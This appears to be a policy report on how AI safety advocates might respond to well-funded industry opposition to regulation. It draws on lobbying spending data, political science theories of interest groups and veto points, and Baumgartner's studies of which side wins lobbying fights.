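# How AI safety advocates can respond when better-funded opponents resist regulation

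## Who is fighting over AI safety rules, and with what resources

AI safety rules are laws and regulations meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as by helping someone attack a power grid or by acting in ways its developers cannot control. Efforts to regulate AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology companies, their investors and their trade associations have fought many of the binding proposals, with budgets that few other groups can match. In this report, safety advocates are people and groups who want binding rules on AI to reduce serious harm, whoever funds them. They usually have less to spend than their opponents.

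### What the rules would require

Most proposals use a few basic measures. A disclosure rule makes a developer give information to the public or the government, such as its plan for dealing with a model that turns out to be dangerous. A testing rule makes the developer check for dangerous abilities before release, sometimes with outside evaluators. An incident reporting rule makes a company tell a public body when something goes wrong. Under licensing, a company needs permission to train or release certain models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the most capable models, cites the permits that governments already require of airlines, power plants, banks and drug makers. Liability lets people injured by an AI system sue, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful without an official telling it how.

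A company may accept a disclosure law, which takes staff time to comply with, and still spend heavily to stop a licensing law, which can keep a product off the market.

In the United States, Congress can set AI safety rules by statute, and federal agencies fill in the detail through notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment in writing, and the agency must consider the comments before it makes the rule final. States can also pass their own laws, unless Congress preempts them by passing a law that cancels or bars theirs. Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), while Congress considered adding it to the tax and spending law that Republicans passed that July. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI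 and Microsoft among the firms that want preemption.

Preemption also changes which side has the harder job. When advocates push a federal safety bill, the companies are defending the policy already in force and need only prevent a vote. Once states have passed their own laws, a company that wants those laws preempted has to get legislation through Congress.

### The case against binding rules

Supporters of preemption argue that state-by-state rules don't suit AI because a developer normally releases one model for the whole country. If each state picks its own definitions, thresholds and reporting deadlines, the developer must satisfy all of them, and the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the other forty-nine. The legal costs burden a start-up more than Google. Advocates reply that preempting state laws without a federal law to replace them would leave nothing in their place.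 Recent events support them, since *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

Opponents also argue that because American rules do not bind Chinese laboratories, slowing American companies gives their foreign rivals time, with military as well as commercial consequences. Washington has been receptive to this argument. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes the Trump administration as aligned with investors who want to speed up the race. The same article notes that the administration approved the sale of sophisticated AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the race comes before every other concern. The strength of the argument depends on the measure. Reporting incidents would take a laboratory very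 little time, while a licensing requirement could delay it by months.

Another objection is that rules end up protecting the firms they were supposed to restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that hasty lawmaking may expose the public to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A few large firms each have a lot riding on a rule and can pay people to follow it for years, while the public's stake is spread over millions of people with little time to do so. Firms also understand a fast-moving technology better than the officials who oversee it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this into an argument against any central AI regulator, because universities, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose from AI and would also press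 a regulator to protect them. The paper concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that would shut out their competitors. That record counts against the popular suspicion that large laboratories favour regulation to crush small ones.

The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to write rules carefully and give regulators their own expertise. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, because industry can use the same advantages in money and knowledge to influence a legislature that is still deciding whether to act.

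### What each side spends

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, Bloomberg Government found. The total excludes the spending companies report for their in-house lobbyists, and it is based on a keyword search that covers self-driving cars, graphics chips and smart glasses. Some of the money came from groups other than AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid its lobbyists more than $1 million, and the songwriters' society ASCAP paid more than Apple or Anthropic.

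Company disclosures provide more recent figures. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) added up the federal filings of 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations. They spent $41.8 million between January and June 2026, about 10% more than in the same months of 2025. Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. The table shows Issue One's second-quarter amounts and some of the subjects the companies listed in their 2026 filings, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

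| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | Some subjects in its 2026 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | tax, digital trade, software patents, cloud computing, AI in education |
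| Anthropic | $1.97 million | export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Meta remained the biggest spender on lobbying in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Spending by the newer companies is clearly rising, but estimates of the amount differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the quarter before. That would make the second-quarter total about $6.1 million, yet Issue One's figures for the three add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees of outside firms to company reports that already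 include them. 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report on the same quarter, gives almost $6 million, which fits the company filings better. Alphabet's figures also vary, probably because Google files through more than one legal entity; Axios, for example, reports $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter.

None of these totals measures spending on AI safety rules alone. US law does not require filers to divide their spending by subject, so Meta's $6 million includes its long fight over children's online safety, and Microsoft's $3 million includes tax and patents. The share spent opposing safety bills could be small. But the filings also miss some efforts to influence policy, because they leave out advertising, public relations and advisers who never register as lobbyists. For example, Bloomberg Government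 reports that TurbineOne, a defence company, works on its AI message with a large lobbying firm that is not registered to lobby for it. The filings cover only Washington, and the companies are active in Brussels too. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Financial Times analysis which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each have more meetings with EU officials than any single European company.

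AI companies have political access as well as money. According to Issue One, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on the White House's AI advisory council. The industry also spends on elections, largely through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in political contributions from the industry before the 2026 midterms, including money to groups that hide their donors.

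Safety groups' resources are harder to measure. Those that lobby Congress file the same reports, but the reports do not cover research, briefings and press work, which take up much of the groups' effort. Many are charities, whose tax returns appear long after the year in question and often do not separate AI policy from other programmes. A few rich donors supply much of the money. The best known are the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. This dependence is a weakness because a group can lose its budget when one donor changes priorities, and opponents can present it as a rich man's project.

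Opponents of AI regulation probably have far more money than safety groups, though lobbying filings don't show how much more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That overstates the imbalance, since wealthy backers and at least one leading AI company fund safety groups.

The richer side does not lead in the evidence it submits publicly. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then extracted every source cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the rest. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study covers only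 written public comments, so it misses what companies tell officials in meetings, and a citation in a comment does not prove that an official acted on it.

### Which tactics reach the news

Lobbying is one tactic among many. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tries to list them all, with 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two people read each of 100 news articles and marked which mechanisms appeared, finding 249 instances. The most common included attempts to shape public debate and breaches or contentious readings of existing law on matters such as copyright and privacy. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

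The catalogue is useful for knowing what to look out for, but its counts are less reliable. The two readers initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35; they settled their differences by discussion. The counts also depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a private forum where researchers shared stories about the subject, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters stories from the months around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

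That 3% contrasts with tens of millions of dollars in disclosed lobbying, and the gap shows the limits of a news sample. Reporters write about a lawsuit or a chief executive's speech because these happen in public, but a private meeting that gets a clause removed goes unreported unless somebody leaks it. Even a complete record of tactics would not show whether they worked, because the study does not record outcomes. To learn that, a researcher would need a list of proposals, a measure of the pressure on each, and the outcomes, including cases where companies pushed hard and lost. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and say that it does not quantify how far capture occurs.

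Another problem with the word "capture" is that the scheme treats "regulation stifles innovation" as a narrative that justifies capture, whether or not the claim is true of the rule in question. Some rules do more harm than good, and a company that points this out is not engaging in capture.

### Why the camps overlap

The AI industry is divided over safety rules. Anthropic sells some of the most capable models in the world, but it also funds political groups that favour safeguards and lobbies on safety standards. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic's donations in the industry's $180 million total, so part of that money came from a company that backs some of what advocates want. Many firms that seek preemption say they would accept a single national standard, so their dispute with advocates is about who writes the rule and how strict it is.

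The camps became more mixed in September 2026. Lau and colleagues recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models. At the end of the month, leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump, who had earlier dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

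Some critics think warnings of existential risk serve AI companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that while cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, AI executives talk about the end of civilisation. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and casts the makers of the technology as the only people able to control it. Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warnings of extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

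*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) listed similar ways that talk of AI risk might benefit companies: it advertises the product's power, attracts investment, and lets a company appear to ask for regulation while its existing products escape it. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge (2025) add that technical claims about safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that suit AI firms.

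The order of events does not prove a motive, and Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on a plan. A company's gain from a warning also doesn't settle whether the warning is true. The events of September 2026 fit both readings. A pause in training is expensive, and a firm that only wanted to distract legislators could have stopped at speeches. But the pledges and the accord were voluntary, and the binding bills stalled, much as the critics would have predicted. Advocates who want companies as allies have reason to ask which of them will support a law that carries penalties and applies to their own models.

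## Theories of when money wins and when it does not

### Why small groups with large stakes organise

Suppose an AI safety law would be worth ten dollars to each of a hundred million people, and a campaign to pass it would cost $20 million. If everyone paid twenty cents, everyone would come out ahead. But no one person's twenty cents would change the result, and people who paid nothing would benefit anyway. Now suppose the same law would cost each of five companies $100 million. Any one of them would gain by funding a $20 million opposing campaign alone, if the campaign was likely to work.

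The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will not voluntarily work for a shared goal, even if they all agree on it, unless somebody forces them to or rewards each of them separately for taking part. American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Small industries can organize without such rewards. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

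Olson argued that the firms in one industry can organise to get a tariff or a tax loophole, but that business as a whole is a large group with the same free-rider problem as consumers. It failed to stop progressive taxation and social welfare laws. By this reasoning, AI developers should do best on narrow questions that no one else has organised around, and worse once AI divides the country and other large groups take sides.

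The National Farmers Organization was asking farmers to hold back produce to raise prices. Olson wrote that its success would tend to refute his theory if it came without violence or separate rewards, but its attempts had failed up to then. American environmental groups were later harder for the theory to explain. According to Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), large foundations paid for some of them at first, courts awarded them legal fees, and many members kept sending small sums because they believed in the cause. Melnick considers Olson's model seriously incomplete rather than wrong.

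The rich donors behind AI safety groups get around the free-rider problem in a similar way. Olson admitted that his theory explains little about philanthropic lobbies. In a footnote, he added that a member of a large group could rationally give to a utopian movement, because even a tiny share of an infinite benefit may be worth more than the gift. Someone who believes that AI could end humanity might reason the same way about slightly reducing that risk.

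Organising is not enough if politicians have no reason to help. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that they do have a reason, because parties need votes and money and an industry can offer both. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, but can't win a majority by refusing, because the voters who pay for those favours hardly notice any one of them. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that they most want to control the entry of new competitors.

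*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points to two developments that conflict with Stigler's theory. Environmental and consumer rules spread in Stigler's time despite industry opposition, though his theory implies that governments should seldom impose costly rules on an industry that fights them. The deregulation of airlines and trucking soon afterwards removed the barriers that he expected firms to defend. His own tests were also weak. He compared when American states began to license 11 occupations, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

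Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Veterinarians, unlike barbers, serve a well-defined set of customers, the livestock farmers, who have a reason to resist licensing together. His general point was that a cohesive group of opponents makes it harder for an industry to get what it wants. An industry that stands to lose money from AI may therefore slow the AI companies down more than a much larger number of mildly worried voters would.

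### Where AI safety rules fall in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that industry influence varied with the kind of policy. He sent students to study regulatory agencies because he considered capture theory misguided, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a summary of the 1980 book of the same name that he edited. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. The table's non-AI examples come from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a set of teaching notes.

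| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | Example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial | closing a tax loophole | licences for the most capable models |
| Many | Few | Client | river and harbour works | preemption with no federal rules in place of state laws |
| Few | Few | Interest group | telecommunications | copyright in training data |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | welfare increases | safety research paid for by taxpayers |

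Most binding AI safety rules belong in the first row. A handful of developers would pay for them, while everyone would benefit from a lower chance of serious harm. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because such policies usually need someone to take up the public's cause and draw attention to it. Preemption belongs in the second row, where industry wins most easily. If policies like AI licensing passed as often without such a person as with one, Wilson's table would be a poor guide.

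A rule can also belong in more than one row. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 brought high fixed costs, which large firms bear more easily than small ones. A strict AI licence could likewise protect the biggest laboratories, and some companies might then support it while others fought it.

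*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter for policy analysts, argues that politics partly determines who pays and who benefits, so who pays and who benefits can't simply explain politics. The chapter therefore sorts political fights by whether each side has an effective organisation. By that measure, AI safety has already become interest group politics, since advocates now have lobbyists and donors, though far fewer than the companies.

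The chapter also describes how supporters of a diffuse benefit can improve their position. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed dozens of loopholes at once and cut tax rates, which gave well-off taxpayers a reason to fight the industries losing their exemptions. An AI bill could similarly combine safety rules with a provision that an organised group badly wants.

### A contest in which spending decides

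Economists often describe lobbying as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Let industry spend *x* to protect a stake of *V*, and advocates spend *y* for a stake of *W*. Industry's expected gain, after its costs, is *V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. It should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when

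*V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

The same reasoning for advocates gives

*W* · *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

Setting the two left-hand sides equal gives *V* · *y* = *W* · *x*, so *x*/*y* = *V*/*W*. Each side spends in proportion to its stake. If industry has $100 million at stake and advocates have $10 million, industry spends about $8.3 million and advocates about $0.83 million. Advocates win 1 time in 11.

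Advocates would gain nothing by matching their opponents' spending, even if a donor lent them the money. Spending $8.3 million would raise their chance of winning to one half, but a one-half chance at a $10 million prize is worth only $5 million.

In the model, a dollar does as much for one side as for the other. If each dollar the advocates spend is instead three times as effective, because volunteers work for nothing or because the press trusts their experts more, the best spending ratio is still 10 to 1, but their chance of winning rises to 3 in 13, or 23%. The result also depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. A tenth full-page advertisement probably changes fewer minds than the first. If influence grows with the square root of spending, advocates win about 24% of the time even when their dollars are no more effective than their opponents'.

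In the model, each side's stakes are what it is willing to pay for, which may be very different from what it stands to lose. The public could have far more to lose over AI safety than the companies do and still contribute almost nothing, for the reasons Olson gives. The model also treats lawmakers as a prize, although they have their own beliefs and ambitions.

Another omission is the status quo. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008) argues that existing policy already reflects the balance of power, because wealthy groups got much of what they wanted in earlier rounds. Further changes in policy should then come from shifts in power or from chance. Power hardly shifts over a few years, so the side with more money need not win the next fight. This argument is less persuasive for AI, because the lack of federal rules owes much to the technology being new, and the companies'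 political power has grown quickly.

The contest model fails if the richer side wins no more often than the poorer side, or if having more money doesn't help the side seeking change. Studies of lobbying fights have found a much weaker link between money and outcomes than the model implies.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

A federal bill typically has to pass a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee and the full Senate, and then be signed by the president. Each of these five stages is a veto point, where the bill can be blocked. If it has a 70% chance of getting through each one, and the chances are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Opponents need to block it only once, so they succeed about 83% of the time.

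Opponents also gain more than supporters from concentrating on one stage. An opponent who halves the bill's chance in one committee halves its chance of becoming law, from about 17% to 8%. To roughly double the original 17%, supporters have to raise the odds from 70% to 80% at all five stages. A company fighting a new federal safety law can therefore spend its money at the stage where the bill is weakest.

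On preemption, the companies need a new law, so the 83% applies to safety advocates. Advocates may be able to stop the bill with the help of one committee chair, or of enough senators to prevent a vote. They don't need a majority in both chambers or the president's support.

States give advocates more chances to pass a bill. If a bill had a 17% chance in each of ten states, and the results were independent, at least one state would pass it about 84% of the time. One strict state may be enough to set the rules nationwide, as supporters of preemption complain. But the companies can also try more than once. If each attempt at preemption had a 17% chance, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 52% of the time.

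In practice, the outcomes of the stages are linked. When one party controls Congress and the White House, a bill that passes the House is more likely to pass the Senate. In the extreme case, where the same people effectively decide all five stages, the chance of passing them all stays at 70%. Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a bill Congress feels it must pass. If that raises the chance of success to 90% at each stage, the proposal passes all five 59% of the time. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* lists this among the standard tactics of client politics because it also keeps the proposal out of sight. Advocates who rely on blocking preemption therefore have to watch spending and defence bills as closely as AI bills.

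If veto points matter this much, anyone seeking change, whether a company or a charity, should usually lose. If well-funded challengers won as often as well-funded defenders of the status quo, that would contradict the theory.

### Drawing more people into the fight

E. E. Schattschneider, in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), compared politics to a street fight in which the onlookers may decide who wins. The side winning in private wants to keep the onlookers out, while the losing side has a reason to widen the scope of conflict by drawing in more people and groups, because newcomers may change the balance.

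Washington lobbyists who defend an existing policy can often just raise doubts about the cost and unintended effects of changing it, since people already know how the policy works. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) draws on more than 300 interviews about 98 randomly chosen federal issues. More than a third of the sides seeking change complained of inattention or lack of support, compared with 17% of the sides defending the status quo. Challengers were twice as likely as defenders to draft legislative language. Over 70% of challengers made a positive case for their policy, compared with fewer than half of defenders.

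Advocates can widen a conflict without recruiting the whole public. Melnick describes how the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers. Newspapers repeated the labels, and election challengers used them. After Nader had roused voters a few times, legislators took the threat seriously even when he didn't act on it. Environmental groups copied the method by naming a "Dirty Dozen" of legislators with bad records.

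Schattschneider's theory would be doubtful if the poorer side did no better as more groups joined the conflict. Newcomers can hurt that side. Some will support the industry, and if the two political parties take opposite positions, a bill that had supporters in both may lose half of them.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) studied the same problem from the business side, using conflicts over corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Culpepper argues that when voters pay little attention to an issue, politicians have little to gain from learning a complicated subject, so they defer to managers who know it well. When voters start to care, politicians have a reason to hear other experts and to oppose business openly. The argument is wrong if business wins just as often on prominent issues as on obscure ones of the same kind.

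On the political science site Good Authority, Hojnacki and three co-authors report that business often succeeded when nobody opposed it, whereas policymakers mostly ignored citizen groups even when they were unopposed. That fits Culpepper's argument, but a lack of opponents is not quite the same as a lack of public attention, since some obscure issues have determined lobbyists on both sides.

News coverage of dangerous AI may help pass a safety bill, but few voters will follow the many obscure questions in it, such as how an agency defines a covered model or what counts as a reportable incident. If Culpepper is right, companies will probably win back some of what they lost in the bill when the agency settles those questions, so advocates need specialists who keep working on them after the press coverage ends.

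### Being ready when an opening comes

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a proposal can fail for years and then pass within months. Kingdon distinguished three largely independent streams: people come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and the public mood change what politicians will support. When the three come together, a policy window opens. Somebody still has to connect a ready proposal to the problem that politicians want to solve before the window closes.

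This makes early drafting valuable for an outspent group. A bill with no chance of passing this year takes few resources to write, and it may be the only workable text available after an accident. Opponents can respond with little effort. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* advises them to call for more study and warn against deciding in the heat of the moment, since public attention soon moves on.

Kingdon's theory is hard to test because, in hindsight, almost any successful law seems to have passed through a policy window. A fair test would identify the windows before looking at which laws passed. If the theory is right, laws passed during those windows should resemble proposals that specialists had already prepared, and disasters should seldom lead to major laws when no proposal was ready. If legislators regularly wrote good laws from scratch after a shock, prepared proposals would matter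 much less than Kingdon thought.

A law may pass and still not achieve its aim. Melnick cites Marver Bernstein, who wrote in 1955 that most regulatory laws come out of brief periods of public anger. Attention then fades, and the agency gradually seeks good relations with the firms it oversees. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s knew this argument and wrote environmental laws with detailed duties, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue. Those provisions gave environmental groups a way to enforce the law after public attention faded.

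### Helping allies and persuading doubters

Lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that they do this because lawmakers are short of time. A lawmaker cares about many issues but has a small staff. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft amendments and a count of likely votes makes it easier for a friendly lawmaker to work on the lobbyist's issue.

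Suppose an AI safety group saves two legislative offices ten hours of work each, and both offices divide their time as before. The group gains one extra hour of work on AI from an office that spends a tenth of its time on the issue, and six from an office that spends six-tenths. It therefore gains the most by helping its strongest ally. Lobbyists gain even more when their help works like a matching grant, available only as the legislator's own staff put time into the same bill.

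Hall and Deardorff's account is encouraging for groups with little campaign money, because it implies that legislators will give access to anyone who can do useful work for a cause they share. Companies still have an advantage, since good policy analysis is expensive and they can pay for more of it. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, add that policymakers strategically induce lobbies to provide this help. A small group could use up its staff's time on requests from friendly offices.

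Hall and Deardorff's theory would be weaker if lobbyists concentrated on undecided legislators even when no close vote was near, or if allies did no more for a cause after receiving help. Hall and Deardorff do expect persuasion when a legislator has only weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt.

In those cases it matters who does the persuading. Lawmakers know that lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate, so they should ask how likely a group would be to support a bad bill. Suppose a lawmaker thinks a safety bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and a safety group would endorse 95% of good bills and 90% of bad ones. The group's endorsement raises the lawmaker's confidence that the bill is good from 50% to only 51% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51). A company that would have to pay for the rule might endorse 30% of good bills and 5% of bad ones, so its endorsement would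 raise the lawmaker's confidence from 50% to 86% (0.30/(0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86).

The calculation changes if the company would gain from a bad bill. Melnick describes how environmentalists joined eastern producers of high-sulphur coal in getting the 1977 Clean Air Act to require equipment that cleans smokestack gases. The rule protected those producers from cleaner western coal, and it was worse for the economy and the environment than the obvious alternatives. If an AI company would endorse 25% of bad bills because they hurt its rivals more than they hurt the company, its support raises the lawmaker's confidence to only 55%.

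If the signalling argument is right, a leading laboratory's endorsement should persuade lawmakers most when the rule would clearly hurt that laboratory more than its competitors. An experiment could test this by showing lawmakers the same bill with different supporters. If they responded equally to a safety group, a company that would lose from the bill and a company that would gain, the argument would be wrong about how lawmakers think.

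## Statistical studies of who wins lobbying fights

### A random sample of 98 issues

In the contest model, a side that spends ten times as much as its opponent wins ten fights out of eleven. Testing that prediction requires a list of fights that does not depend on news coverage. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) built such a list for the US federal government in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently.

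The answers produced the 98 issues, from 1999 to 2002, that Hojnacki and colleagues also used. Some were national controversies, such as permanent normal trade relations with China. Others were obscure, such as how much Medicaid should pay clinical social workers for treating patients in nursing facilities. The researchers followed each issue for four years. They identified 2,221 important participants and sorted them into 214 sides, grouping everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. About 40% of the participants were government officials, because the study counted officials who campaigned for a bill, such as committee chairs, as advocates alongside lobbyists.

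Policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four years. It changed on the other 40, and on 27 of those the change was significant. On 62 of the 98 issues, advocates had been at work before the study began and were still at work two years later. If a donor funds only one attempt to pass an AI safety bill, that attempt will therefore probably fail.

### How often the richer side won

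Baumgartner and colleagues looked at each organisation's campaign contributions, lobbying spending, assets, membership and number of former officials working as its lobbyists. None of these had a correlation with success as high as 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that success rose in perfect step with the resource. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so each measure accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success.

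That test is weak because a tiny charity wins whenever a giant company on the same side wins. A better test adds up the resources of everyone on a side. On that test, the highest correlation between a side's money and its success was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues write in their own synopsis that resources explain under 5% of success.

They also directly compared the opposing sides on each issue. Their July 2008 manuscript and Baumgartner's November 2008 lecture slides give different results, perhaps because the count in the slides left out ties.

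| Side with more of this resource | Won (July) | Won (November) | Issues compared (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level government allies | 45% | 78% | 23 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 63% | 35 |
| Mid-level government allies | 56% | 60% | 48 |
| Business wealth | 48% | 53% | 34 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 52% | 58 |
| Association wealth | 55% | 50% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 50% | 58 |
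| Members | 53% | 50% | 58 |

The November figures are the ones to use. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2014) cites the published book for the 78% figure and the 50% figure on campaign contributions. "High-level allies" here means the White House and the party leaders in Congress.

The result for high-level allies, 18 wins on 23 issues (78%), is hard to explain by chance. A fair coin tossed 23 times would land heads 18 or more times in only about one of every 190 sets of tosses. The result for former officials, 22 wins in 35, is much weaker evidence, since a fair coin would match or beat it in about one of every 11 sets.

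The result for money is less conclusive than it looks. Baumgartner and colleagues reason that if money bought influence, the richer side would win about 80% of the time, or at least 60%. But with only 58 issues, the margin of error around a 50% success rate is about 13 percentage points, so the study rules out 80% but not 60%. Winning 60% of the time would be a small advantage in any one fight, but it would add up to a large one over hundreds of fights.

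A later chapter of the book does find an effect of money. The researchers combined ten measures of resources into an index and subtracted the opponents' total from each side's own. They then estimated how this advantage changed a side's chances, holding constant other factors such as the White House's position. Between the 20th percentile, where a side was poorer than its opponents, and the 80th, the chance of success after two years rose from 76% to 94% for defenders of existing policy and from 17% to 32% for sides seeking change. After four years, the benefit was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for sides seeking change.

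By this estimate, a safety group that went from having less money than its opponents to having more would nearly double its chance of changing policy in the short run, but would still probably fail to change it.

The administration's position mattered more than money. Defenders kept existing policy 88% of the time when the administration was not pushing for change, and only 29% when it was. Challengers succeeded 24% of the time when the administration was not defending existing policy, and 6% when it was. An administration that opposes a federal AI safety bill may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the companies' lobbying budgets. For the same reason, preemption is a much greater threat when the White House campaigns for it than when only companies do.

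One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 issues. The richer side won six of the seven where it was defending existing policy and five of the twelve where it was seeking change. Baumgartner and colleagues take this as a sign that a big advantage helps, but the richer side's 42% success rate when seeking change is almost the same as the 41% of all issues on which policy changed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that money is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. If so, AI companies' budgets should help them more against a new safety bill than in a campaign for preemption.

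### Why money can matter without deciding the outcome

Rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side. When Baumgartner and colleagues compared each organisation's resources with those of its allies, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.31, so a group's wealth was only weakly related to its allies' wealth. Mahoney and Baumgartner give the example of President Clinton's Patients' Bill of Rights. Its opponents, who included the US Chamber of Commerce, insurers and car makers, reported spending $41 million on lobbying, while its supporters reported $20 million. But the biggest single spender, the American Medical Association, supported the bill.

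A very small group can also find powerful allies. ACT UP, an AIDS campaign with no lobbyists or paid staff, wanted to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders. The drug industry's trade association opposed the proposal and had few allies, while ACT UP's many allies narrowed the gap in resources without closing it. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

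Opponents also respond to each other. The correlation between the two sides' resources was 0.44 on issues where policy didn't change and 0.40 where it did. When both sides raise their budgets, neither gains much, but either might lose badly by stopping. Lobbyists also choose where to spend their money. A company may spend little on a fight it expects to win easily and a lot on one it is losing, which would make money look less effective than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets lobbied, as a few experiments have done.

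Another reason is that earlier rounds of lobbying have already shaped existing policy, which is why Baumgartner expected no link at all. With student loans, for example, banks lent the money and collected fees while the federal government guaranteed repayment, so the banks took no risk. They didn't have to win anything new in 1999 to keep benefiting.

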